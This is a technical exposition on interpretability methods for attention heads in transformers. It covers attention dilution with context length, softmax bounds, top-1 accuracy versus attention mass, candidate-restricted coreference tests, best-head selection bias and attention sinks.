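A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each step has its own query position. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps in the needle-in-a-haystack task. They counted a head as retrieving at a step if the token it attended to most was part of the needle and was also the token the model wrote next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads met this condition at each step, but 238 met it at least once. The retrieving heads also changed quickly. From one step to the next, the overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.28.

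They then compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most on average over a dataset. The overlap was 0.35, which means that roughly nine of the 13 active heads were on the list. With a list of 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12. The highest possible overlap between 13 heads and a list of 100 is 0.13, so nearly all of the active heads must have been on the longer list, although Lin and colleagues conclude that even long lists miss most of them. The average therefore identifies the heads that retrieve, but not which of them are active at a given step.

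The difference between steps affects what the model writes. Lin and colleagues found that masking the heads active at the current step impaired retrieval much more than masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list. The test somewhat favours the active heads, because the researchers selected them using the token the model was about to write.

Averaging over heads also mixes cases, which entropy can reveal. Entropy is zero when one position gets all of the attention and highest when all positions get the same amount. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both the average of the heads' own entropies and the entropy of their averaged attention for an image model. In a version trained with two added objectives, the average per head was lower than in the original, but the entropy of the averaged attention was still high. Single heads concentrated on small regions,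 and together they covered much of the image. In the extreme case, if eight heads each put all their attention on a different position, each head has zero entropy, but their averaged attention has the entropy of an even spread over eight positions. The same comparison works for averages over examples or templates. A large gap means that the rows in the average differ from one another.

### Showing the distribution

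The most direct remedy is a histogram of the attention weight on the referent, with one value per example. If there is no room for one, a few summary statistics can replace it. The three heads below all have a mean attention mass of 0.45.

| Weight on the referent | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Examples at 0.3 or more | Examples at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
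| P: always 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| Q: 0.9 or 0, equally often | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Any value from 0 to 0.9, all equally likely | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 67% | 44% |

The share of examples at 0.5 or more is similar for Q (50%) and the last head (44%), but adding a second threshold of 0.3 separates them. At 0.3, the last head's share rises to 67%, while Q's stays at 50% because none of its examples fall between 0.3 and 0.5.

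*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) uses the same reasoning to sort the heads of BLOOM, a family of open language models, by how much attention they give to the first token. In a histogram of 384 heads from one model, most lie near 0 or above 0.8 and very few lie in between, so a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 would sort them almost exactly as 0.5 does. But each value describes a whole head, so one of the few heads near 0.5 could still have some examples near 0 and others near 1.

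A histogram of a few dozen examples can have two humps by chance. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) uses a stricter test to check whether a two-part pattern in the attention of language models also occurs in image and audio models. The test requires a deep enough trough between two fitted peaks, so lacking a single peak is not enough to pass. Neither the image models nor the audio models passed.

The choice of threshold should also be justified. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines retrieval as successful if the weight on the needle reaches a chosen value between 0 and 1. For a single-token referent, 0.5 is a natural choice, because a token with more than half of the attention always ranks first. But in long texts, a referent may rank first with far less than half of the attention.

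A histogram can show that there are two groups of examples, but not what separates them. Finding that out requires splitting the examples by some condition, such as the template, the distance to the referent or the step in the answer, and reporting a mean for each subset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applies this idea to what a head adds to the residual stream. It averages the head's output once over all contexts with the same type of query token, and again over contexts that share a further condition. Splitting helps only if the researcher chooses the right condition. If Vig and Belinkov had split their sentences by topic, head 4-11 would probably have scored about 0.42 on every topic. Reading a few examples from each peak of the histogram is a quick way to find a better condition.

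### How the weight falls as the text grows

Suppose the referent has a score of *s* and each of the other *n* − 1 tokens has a score of *s* − *d*. The softmax then gives the referent a weight of exp(*s*) divided by exp(*s*) + (*n* − 1)exp(*s* − *d*). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*s*) leaves

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-d}}$$

With a gap of *d* = 6, the referent gets about 403 times as much weight as any single rival, however long the text is. Its share of the total still falls:

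| Tokens in view | Weight on the referent for *d* = 6 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 15.2 |

Top-1 accuracy is 100% in every row. To keep the referent's weight at 0.80, the gap has to grow by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, each time the text becomes ten times longer. Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that to guarantee the referent a fixed weight whatever the other tokens are, its score has to exceed the next-highest score by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

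A head can therefore appear to switch on and off just because the texts in the test set differ in length. If half of the texts have 100 tokens and half have 10,000, a head with a gap of 6 in every example has a mean attention mass of 0.42, the same as head 4-11's alignment score. Its histogram of attention mass also has two peaks, at 0.80 and 0.04.

Real rivals don't all have the same score. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) gives a version of the formula that replaces exp(−*d*) with the average of exp(−gap) over all rivals. Because of the exponential, a few rivals with small gaps can outweigh many with large ones. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if all 999 rivals have a gap of 6, the referent gets 0.29 of the attention. If ten of them have a gap of 1 and the other 989 have a gap of 10, the referent gets only 0.21, and nearly all of the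 remaining attention goes to those ten.

Singh and colleagues tested the formula on a one-head model trained to copy the token at a fixed distance from the end of the sequence. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and the position encoding depended only on the distance between tokens. When the target was the second-to-last token, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. Average attention peaked on the target at every length in all eight training runs, but they averaged over 4,096 sequences before locating the peak, so another token may have ranked first in some of them. A linear fit of the inverse of the target's weight against sequence length explained 91% to 94% of the variation, depending on the distance to the target.

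### Why scores cannot keep up indefinitely

In principle, a model could learn to widen the gap as texts grow. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that standard transformers cannot do so without limit. If all scores in a row lie within a range of width *δ*, the largest exponential is at most exp(*δ*) times the smallest, so every weight satisfies

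$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

As *n* grows, all weights shrink toward zero in proportion to 1/*n*. The rest of the proof shows that the scores have a limited range. A finite vocabulary gives the model only finitely many starting vectors. Each layer is a continuous function, and attention only takes weighted averages, so the vectors stay within fixed bounds however many tokens there are. Queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded too. So for any head that attends to the whole text, no token can get more than, say, 1% of the attention once the text is long enough.

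How long that is depends on *δ*. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two open models from Google and found an average range of 5.69 in the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 in those of Gemma 7B. A gap of 6 is therefore slightly above average for these models. With a range of 5.69, no token can get more than about 7% of the attention over 4,000 tokens, and the limit drops to 1% at about 30,000 tokens. But ranges in Gemma 2B went up to 14.78. A head with that range could still give one token 99.8% of the attention over 4,000 tokens, and its limit would drop to 1% only at about 260 million. The theorem holds for every such head, but it has little practical effect on those with the widest ranges at the context lengths people use.

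Veličković and colleagues trained a single-head model to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The items came from the same distribution at every set size, but attention spread from the largest item to the others as the set grew.

The formula's assumptions do not hold for every model. *Softpick* (2025) mentions that Llama 4 scales attention scores with the length of the text, so the gaps between them need not stay constant. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that an additional token always lowers every other weight under the softmax. They instead use entmax, which sets the weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero, so an additional token with a low enough score does not change the other weights. Mean attention mass in such a model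 can stay constant while irrelevant text accumulates.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they trained to read a collection of documents and write the code number of the one that answers a question. The model received 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in testing. The attention figures below come from layer 19, at the last token before the answer. The weight is the median over six heads that carry the retrieval signal. The share of the output is the length of the vector that comes from the correct document, divided by the length of the layer's whole attention output.

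| Documents | Weight on the correct document | Its share of the output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The length formula predicts only part of this fall. If the scores had stayed the same, a collection 20 times as large would have divided the odds (the weight on the correct document relative to the weight on everything else) by 20, and the correct document's weight would have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.2. The odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800. In natural logarithms, that is a drop of 7.94, of which 3.00 comes from the larger collection and 4.94 from a decline in the correct document's score relative to the rest. By Gollapudi and colleagues' own breakdown, the number of documents explains less than half of the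 collapse, although they attribute the collapse to attention dilution.

The correct document also ranked first less often as the number of documents grew. With 500 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads scored it above all others for 98% of the questions. That share fell to 51% with 2,500 documents and 8% with 10,000. The clean case in the length formula, where the referent always ranks first, therefore only partly describes this model, and a rank-based metric would also have shown much of the damage.

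The choice of heads also affects the result. Gollapudi and colleagues left out six heads that attend by default to material found in every document and therefore give the correct document the same 1/*N* share as any other. They note that including these heads would have hidden most of the collapse.

### A weaker output at the same rank

A head's output is a weighted sum, so a fall in attention mass on the referent changes what the output contains. When the referent's weight drops from 0.80 to 0.04, its contribution shrinks by a factor of about 20 and the other tokens supply the rest, but top-1 accuracy is 100% before and after.

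In the million-token study, text from wrong documents took the referent's place in the layer's attention output as the context grew. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the length of the output vector fell by only 36%, while the part that came from the text of wrong documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87 of that length. (The parts point in different directions, so their lengths don't add up to one.) The outputs for different questions also became more alike, with their median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rising from 0.47 to 0.90. Later layers thus still received a sizable vector, but it contained almost nothing about the correct document.

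An experiment by Veličković and colleagues separates the effect of weight from that of rank. They divided the attention scores of their trained one-head model by a number below 1, chosen from the entropy of each row. This widens the gaps between scores, so the top tokens gain weight, but the order of the tokens, and therefore the head's top-1 accuracy, stays the same. The model's answers still improved, from 53.8% to 57.7% correct with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. These gains are small, but only the larger weights can have caused them.

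Gollapudi and colleagues got a much larger gain by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, *N*. If the correct document scores Δ higher than a typical other document and the multiplier is *s* log *N*, its weight is roughly 1/(1 + *N*<sup>1−*s*Δ</sup>), which no longer shrinks as *N* grows once *s*Δ exceeds 1. With 10,000 documents, the weight on the correct one rose from 0.0018 to 0.0195, and the share of correct answers rose from 0.2% to more than 16%. This comparison isolates the multiplier's effect less well, because they trained a new model with the multiplier and it learned different scores.

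### Dividing by the uniform expectation

A weight of 0.0195 is tiny in a text of 100 tokens but substantial among 10,000 documents. To compare results across context lengths, some researchers divide the attention mass by the referent's share under uniform attention, which is *k*/*n* for *k* referent tokens among *n*.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) uses this attention ratio to study repeated words in 15 language models. Ren and Wang showed each model the same word several times, with other words in between, and measured how much attention went back to its earlier occurrences. A ratio of 1 means those occurrences got as much attention as they would if it were spread evenly. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, had ratios consistently above 1. Among the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 models, the ratio fell with size and was below 1 in the largest. Ren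 and Wang suggest that instruction training may suppress the retrieval of earlier occurrences.

A ratio below 1 is weak evidence of suppression. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a default token and spreads the rest evenly, every other token has a ratio of about 0.4, even though none of them gets less attention than the others. Ren and Wang average over all the heads in a layer, and the steps they list for computing the ratio do not include removing default tokens. A change in how much attention goes to such tokens could therefore produce the same result.

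The ratio also overcorrects for length. With a constant gap of 6, the ratio rises from 80 at 100 tokens to 288 at 1,000 and 388 at 10,000, while the weight falls from 0.80 to 0.04. One reason is that a single-token referent in a text of 100 tokens cannot have a ratio above 100, even if it gets all of the attention. Ren and Wang found lower ratios in their second task and attributed this to its longer contexts, which spread attention more broadly. But if the added tokens score no higher than the old ones, a longer context lowers the mass and slightly raises the ratio. The lower ratios must have another cause, such as a smaller gap or more attention to default tokens.

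A model can give the correct document many times more attention than an even spread would and still fail. In the million-token study, an even spread over 10,000 documents would give each one 0.0001. The correct document received 0.0018, which is 18 times as much, yet the model answered almost no questions correctly.

The length formula suggests a better correction. Solving it for *d* gives the gap that would produce the observed weight if all rivals had equal scores:

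$$\hat{d} = \ln\frac{(n-1)\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The gap is 6 at every length for the constant head. For the million-token model, with documents in place of tokens, it falls from 7.8 with 500 documents to 2.9 with 10,000, which shows that the model's ability to tell the correct document from the others declined along with the weight. The gap doesn't measure how much of the output comes from the referent, so it cannot replace the raw mass. It also has to be calculated separately for each example. Head Q's mean of 0.45 over eleven tokens gives a gap of 2.1, but the gap is 4.5 in the half of the examples where Q attends to the referent, and in the other half the referent scores far below the competing tokens.

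## How top-1 accuracy depends on the competing tokens

Competing tokens can together receive most of the attention without lowering top-1 accuracy, even if there are thousands of them, as long as each receives less than the referent. A single token that receives more than the referent is enough to cause a miss. In both rows below, the referent has an attention mass of 0.30.

| | Referent | Largest rival | Six other tokens | Result |
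|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even competition | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 each | hit |
| One strong competitor | 0.30 | 0.35 | about 0.06 each | miss |

How the six other tokens divide the remaining attention affects top-1 accuracy only if one of them receives more than the referent. Their number also matters, because a referent with weight *a* can rank first only if at least (1 − *a*)/*a* other tokens share the remaining 1 − *a*. That means at least three other tokens for a weight of 0.30 and at least 24 for a weight of 0.04. To interpret a top-1 accuracy, a reader has to know which tokens competed and how well a simple rule picks the referent from the same tokens.

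### Margin and rank

The margin is the referent's weight minus the largest weight on a competing token. It is 0.20 in the first row of the table and −0.05 in the second. Top-1 accuracy depends only on the margin's sign, so a margin of 0.001 counts the same as a margin of 0.9.

When two tokens receive nearly equal attention, a small difference between them can greatly change top-1 accuracy. The one-head model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* attends about equally to two names. Suppose such a head always gives the first name 0.001 more attention than the second, and gives every other token less than either name. Its top-1 accuracy is 50% if the first name is correct in half of the prompts, and 100% if the first name is always correct. Its mean attention mass on the correct name is almost the same in both tests.

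The margin can also be measured as the gap between the two scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the weights:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{\text{referent}}}{\alpha_{\text{rival}}} = s_{\text{referent}} - s_{\text{rival}}$$

For weights of 0.30 and 0.10, this log margin is 1.10. Like the gap in the length formula, it doesn't change when irrelevant text takes some of the attention, so it is better for comparing texts of different lengths. The plain margin is closer to what the head mixes into its output.

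Rank distinguishes a referent in second place behind a comma from one in 500th place, while top-1 accuracy scores both as zero. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) gives the most attended position rank 1 and assigns tied positions the average of their ranks, so two tokens tied for first place each get 1.5. Many programs instead return whichever of the two comes first in the text, which favours early referents. The paper compares the rankings of two versions of a model and ignores differences beyond rank 10,000, since positions that far down receive hardly any attention. For a single referent, the median rank over examples is a sensible summary because a few very bad ranks can dominate a mean.

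### Pronouns in film subtitles

A study of pronoun translation shows how much the competing tokens can change a result. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer to translate English film subtitles into Russian, with the previous sentence as context. The Russian word for "it" depends on the grammatical gender of the noun it stands for, so finding that noun helps the model. Information from the previous sentence can reach the translation only through one attention layer, whose weights they averaged over its heads.

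They took the context word with the largest average weight, leaving out punctuation and the markers at the start and end of the sentence, which receive much attention by default. They counted an agreement if this word was in the phrase chosen by CoreNLP, a program that links pronouns to their antecedents. For comparison, they picked a random noun, the first noun or the last noun of the context sentence.

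| Pronoun and contexts | Random noun | First noun | Last noun | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it", all | 69% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| "it", more than one noun | 40% | 36% | 52% | 58% |
| "you", all | 76% | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| "you", more than one noun | 42% | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| "I", all | 74% | 81% | 73% | 78% |
| "I", more than one noun | 39% | 56% | 35% | 62% |

Over all contexts, attention is no more accurate for "it" than choosing a random noun, and less accurate than choosing the last noun. When the context contains more than one noun, attention is more accurate than every rule for all three pronouns.

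The reversal comes from contexts with a single noun, where the three rules have only one word to choose from and are always right, but the highest attention weight can still fall on a verb or an adverb. The figures for "it" imply that between 42% and 48% of its contexts had only one noun, and that the highest weight fell within that noun's phrase in a little over 80% of them. If Voita and colleagues had also restricted attention to nouns, its overall agreement would have been about 77%, higher than that of all three rules, even without any gain in the other contexts.

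The labels also affected the result. Voita and colleagues had people annotate 500 of the examples with "it" and more than one noun, and kept the 79% in which they linked "it" to a noun in the context. Against these human labels, attention was right in 72% of cases, CoreNLP in 77% and the last noun in 54%. Attention and CoreNLP often failed on different examples. Both were right in 53% of cases, only attention in 19%, only CoreNLP in 24% and neither in 4%. If the labels for these examples had come from CoreNLP, attention could have scored at most 57%, because the 19% that only attention got right would have counted as misses.

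### BERT heads against simple rules

Clark and colleagues tested their BERT heads on a harder task than the simple rules they used for comparison. For the heads, every other word in a passage of up to 128 tokens was a candidate antecedent, while the rules selected only from phrases that annotators had marked as mentions. The best head, 5-4, put the most attention on a correct antecedent in 65% of cases.

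| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |

The rule-based system first looks for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for a match in number, gender and person. The attention head's accuracy is within four points of the system's, even though the head has more words to choose from. The head's lead over word matching is smallest for proper names, where a repeated surname often identifies the referent, and largest for other nouns. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms.

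They also tested whether heads follow grammatical relations. For comparison, they used a fixed offset, which always picks the word a set number of places away, and chose the best offset for each relation.

| From | To | Best head | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") | its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Direct object | its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |
| Adjective | its noun | 75.6% | 68.3% (next word) |
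| Preposition | the word it depends on | 66.7% | 61.8% (previous word) |
| Particle ("up" in "give up") | its verb | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) |
| First noun of a compound | its main noun | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |

The 99.1% accuracy for particles is the highest in the table, but it is less impressive than the 86.8% for direct objects because always choosing the previous word gets 91.4% of particles right. For compounds, the best head, 4-10, beats always choosing the next word by only 0.2 points, so the compound test cannot show that this head does more than attend to the next word. It does do more, because it is also the best head for the auxiliary verb of a passive, with 82.5% against 40.5% for the best offset.

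*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in the larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads. The best head reached 86.4% for direct objects, compared with 40.5% for a fixed offset, but for adjectives it reached only 84.0%, compared with 78.7%. In RoBERTa, which has the same design and more training, the best head's lead for adjectives shrank to 0.6 points.

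### All tokens or only the candidates

When a pronoun could refer to either of two people, a researcher may care only about which of them gets more attention. The researcher then finds the largest weight only among the candidates, ignoring commas, verbs and default tokens.

*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) tested lists of candidate names of different lengths. Its corpus, GAP, contains Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun such as "she" could refer to either of two named people of the same gender. The researchers tested the 48 attention heads that process the English text in an English-to-German translation model. For each head, they chose the candidate name that attended most to the pronoun. The candidates were either all the personal names that a program found in the passage or only the two names given in the corpus. They measured performance with F1 scores, which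 combine the share of chosen pronoun-name links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method finds.

| Method | All names | Two given names |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Nearest name | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Best attention head | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Name with the same grammatical role | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Shortening the list of candidates raises the head's top-1 accuracy by 3.1 points but reduces its lead over random choice from 13.5 points to 9.1. Its lead over always choosing the nearest name hardly changes. Accuracy can therefore rise after candidates are removed entirely because the test has become easier.

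A forced choice also cannot represent "none of these". In 490 of the corpus's 4,454 passages, the pronoun refers to neither of the two names, so any choice between them is wrong.

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, combined the candidates' attention weights with the largest-weight rule. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the candidates for "it" are the trophy and the suitcase. Each of BERT's 144 heads contributes its weight on the candidate it attends to more, and nothing for the other. A candidate's score is its share of the total contributed by all heads. Suppose two heads each give the suitcase 0.06 and the trophy 0.05, and a third gives the trophy 0.30 and the suitcase 0.02. The suitcase has the larger weight in two of the three heads, but the trophy is the final answer because its contributions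 total 0.30, against 0.12 for the suitcase.

The method was correct on 60.3% of 273 sentences of this kind, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of 60 questions, it scored 68.3%, one question better than the best earlier system (66.7%). These results show that information about the antecedent is spread over BERT's heads, but they don't identify a head that finds the antecedent.

A candidate list can also be used with attention mass. The candidate-normalised mass is the referent's share of the attention that goes to the candidates. If *R* is the set of referent tokens and *C* the set of all candidate tokens, including the referent's, then

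$$c = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{qj}}{\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{qj}}$$

*Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) defines a "confusion score" as the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct noun's share of the attention to the candidate nouns, after averaging BERT's attention weights over the heads of each layer. The score is 0 if the correct noun gets all of that attention, 1 if two nouns split it evenly, and about 1.6 if three do.

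The average score was 0.97 for "the cat near the dog does sleep", where the verb belongs to the cat, and 0.81 for "the cat that can comfort the dogs". These scores correspond to typical shares of 51% and 57% for the cat, so the grammar of the sentence had a consistent but small effect.

Adding a candidate changes the scale of the score. The score was 1.01 for "the lord could comfort the wizard by himself". It rose to 1.57 when Lin and colleagues added a clause about a prince whom the lord can hurt, although grammar rules out the prince as the referent of "himself". Splitting attention evenly among the candidates would have raised the score by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the heads, BERT gave the prince about as much attention as it gave each of the other two men.

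The candidate-normalised mass doesn't depend on how much attention goes to tokens outside the list. This is useful for comparing candidates, but it can hide that a head mostly attends elsewhere. If a head gives Mary 0.02, John 0.01 and a comma 0.97, Mary gets two thirds of the candidates' attention and counts as a top-1 hit among them, but contributes very little to the head's weighted sum. Reporting the candidates' total attention (0.03 here) alongside Mary's share shows how little attention the candidates receive.

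Trinley and colleagues make a similar choice about a model's output. They compare only the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" when testing which pronoun a model continues with, because a word such as "the" can be more probable than any of them. Like a candidate-restricted argmax, their accuracy score measures the choice among the options, not whether the model would have written one of them.

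### Repeated mentions and plural referents

Repeated mentions can split the attention on a referent, just as the fragments of a split word can. If a text names Mary twice and John once, "John" may rank first even though Mary receives more attention in total. Clark and colleagues' rule, which accepts any earlier mention, doesn't help because neither mention of Mary ranks first. Webster and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the weights of all occurrences of the same token before comparing names. Their method favors names that occur often, so it needs a baseline that picks the most frequent name. On GAP, choosing the nearest candidate that contains the most frequent name token scored 47.7, while the best head scored 55.0, so frequency alone can't explain the head's score.

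The tokens of a plural referent stand for different people. A head that supports predicting "them" after "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" should attend to both women, but only one token can rank first. Dang and colleagues generated 300 such sentences to study Qwen3-1.7B, along with 300 that replace the sister with a bike. The verbs in the second set, such as "wave at", don't suit a bike, so "her" is the natural continuation.

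With activation patching from the bike sentences to the sister sentences, they found that two heads in layer 23, numbers 12 and 13, had the strongest effect on the probability of the plural pronoun. From the last token, "at", head 12 attends most to "Mary" and "sister", with more weight on "sister". In the bike sentences it attends to "Mary". The accuracy of this head depends on the label:

- If only "Mary" counts as the referent, the sister sentences tend to be misses.
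- If both women count, they are hits, but a head that ignored Mary completely would get the same score.

Suppose two heads each give the two women a total mass of 0.7, but one splits it into 0.3 and 0.4 while the other gives it all to the sister. Koehn and Knowles's strict rule for words with several partners would distinguish these heads. The smaller of the two weights would too, since it is 0.3 for the first head and 0 for the second.

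Dang and colleagues instead subtracted the weight on the first entity from the weight on the second. Top-1 accuracy discards the size of this difference. The difference correlated with how much more probable the plural pronoun was than the singular one, with *r* = 0.78 for head 12 and 0.77 for head 13. But their plot combines the sentences about a sister with those about a bike, so part of the correlation may come from the contrast between the two kinds of sentence. A correlation within the sister sentences alone would be stronger evidence that the weights vary with the model's preference from case to case.

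An earlier head, head 9 in layer 17, seems to assemble the group. It attends from "at" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with slightly more weight on "and" and "sister". A label that includes only the two nouns would treat "and" as a competitor, even though it joins the women into a group. When Dang and colleagues replaced "and" with "with", the head gave almost no attention to the second person. The models' predictions also changed. In a regression on about 350 prompts, two names of different gender joined by "and" made the plural pronoun more probable than the singular by an estimated 0.33. When the names were joined by "with", the plural was less probable by 0.34. A fixed label that always includes both people would therefore not match the pronoun the model predicts in many of the "with" sentences.

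Some datasets leave such cases out. Webster and colleagues' annotators judged that the pronoun referred to both names in 1,016 of 8,604 passages, for example because a passage gave someone's stage name and married name. The final corpus excludes these passages.

### Picking the best of many heads

Researchers often score every head and report the best one. If they use the same examples for both steps, the winner's accuracy is too high on average, because a head can come first partly through luck. Suppose every head chooses between two candidates at random and independently of the others. Their true accuracy is 50%, but the best observed accuracy would be about as follows:

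| Examples | Best of 144 heads | Best of 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 51.3% | 51.6% |

Real heads aren't independent, but there is a limit that holds for any degree of similarity between them. For *K* heads and *N* independent examples, the winner's observed accuracy exceeds its true accuracy on average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2N}}$$

For 144 heads, that is 16 percentage points with 100 examples and 1.6 with 10,000. The problem is worst when many heads have similar scores and nearly disappears when one head is far ahead, because luck then has little influence on which head scores highest.

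The GAP result belongs to the second kind. Webster and colleagues picked their best head by its score on the development set, the part of the corpus meant for trying out methods, and reported that same score, 55.0. Their results on the separate test set don't include the head. Still, chance alone can't account for its lead, because the development set has 2,000 passages and most of the other heads scored between 45 and 47. The score of a random name, 41.5, is too low a baseline, because a typical head with no special role does about as well as picking the nearest name.

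Small samples are more of a problem in Htut and colleagues' results for clauses used as the subject of a sentence. Every accuracy they report for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests they had only 27 examples. The best head of the original BERT reached 48.1%, and the best head of a version trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 63.0%. With 27 examples, that is 13 correct against 17. Htut and colleagues cite this relation as part of their evidence that the further training helps with long-distance grammar, but a difference of four examples is weak support when each score comes from the best of 384 heads.

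They also ran the same search on a BERT with random weights. Its best heads scored between 11% and 22%, depending on the relation, with the highest score on those same clauses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control. Its title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses, because they ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper warns that an effect can be large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network.

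For adjectives, the best trained head scored 84.0%, the best head in the random network 11.1%, and a fixed offset 78.7%. The comparison with the random network shows that training produced the behaviour, but only the comparison with the offset shows that most of the trained head's accuracy could come from attention to a neighbouring word.

Mean attention mass has the same selection problem. *Start Making Sense(s)* singled out a head in Pythia-14M because its average weight on the disambiguating word was about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. The larger Pythia-410M had more heads with unusually high averages, as one would expect. When the researchers tested whether a head's attention rose with the model's performance during training, they corrected for the number of tests. This correction reduces false discoveries but doesn't remove the upward bias in the selected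 head's score.

Heads can be chosen on one set of data and measured on another. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models gather evidence over a series of games, chose the heads that attend most to the relevant letters on some blocks of conversation and measured their attention on others. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024), which uses attention to estimate how reliable a model's answers are, selects heads on a validation set and averages the top ten, because noise in a small set can affect which head ranks first. The ten heads together gave better estimates than the top head alone or the average of all heads.

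## Tokens that receive attention by default

Many heads attend to the same competing token in almost every text, often the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve puts them on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which keeps the weighted sum small. A sink lowers both metrics. Researchers usually exclude it from the calculation, but this can make an idle head appear to be very good at attending to the correct referent.

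### Separators in BERT and first tokens in GPT-2

BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. Two separators among 128 tokens would receive 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, but Clark and colleagues found that they received more than half of it in layers 6 to 10. More than 90% of the attention from a separator went to itself and the other separator. This suggests that separators don't collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because heads should then attend broadly from the separator to the passage.

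Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator serves as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also computed gradients, which measure how much BERT's prediction error changes when an attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so slight changes in that attention hardly affected the output.

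Ordinary text in GPT-2 small has no separator tokens, so the first token receives attention by default instead. Vig and Belinkov, who called this "null attention", found that the first token received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads.

### Why softmax heads need a default

If sinks form because the weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should eliminate them. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one.

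*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax model to have a sink. In the paper's task, a head must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the head gives ordinary tokens a noticeable weight at a position without a trigger, the value matrix must map those tokens to almost nothing for the output to be zero. But then the head can't recover their average at the trigger. So a one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all of its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention. This kind of attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't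 make the weights sum to one.

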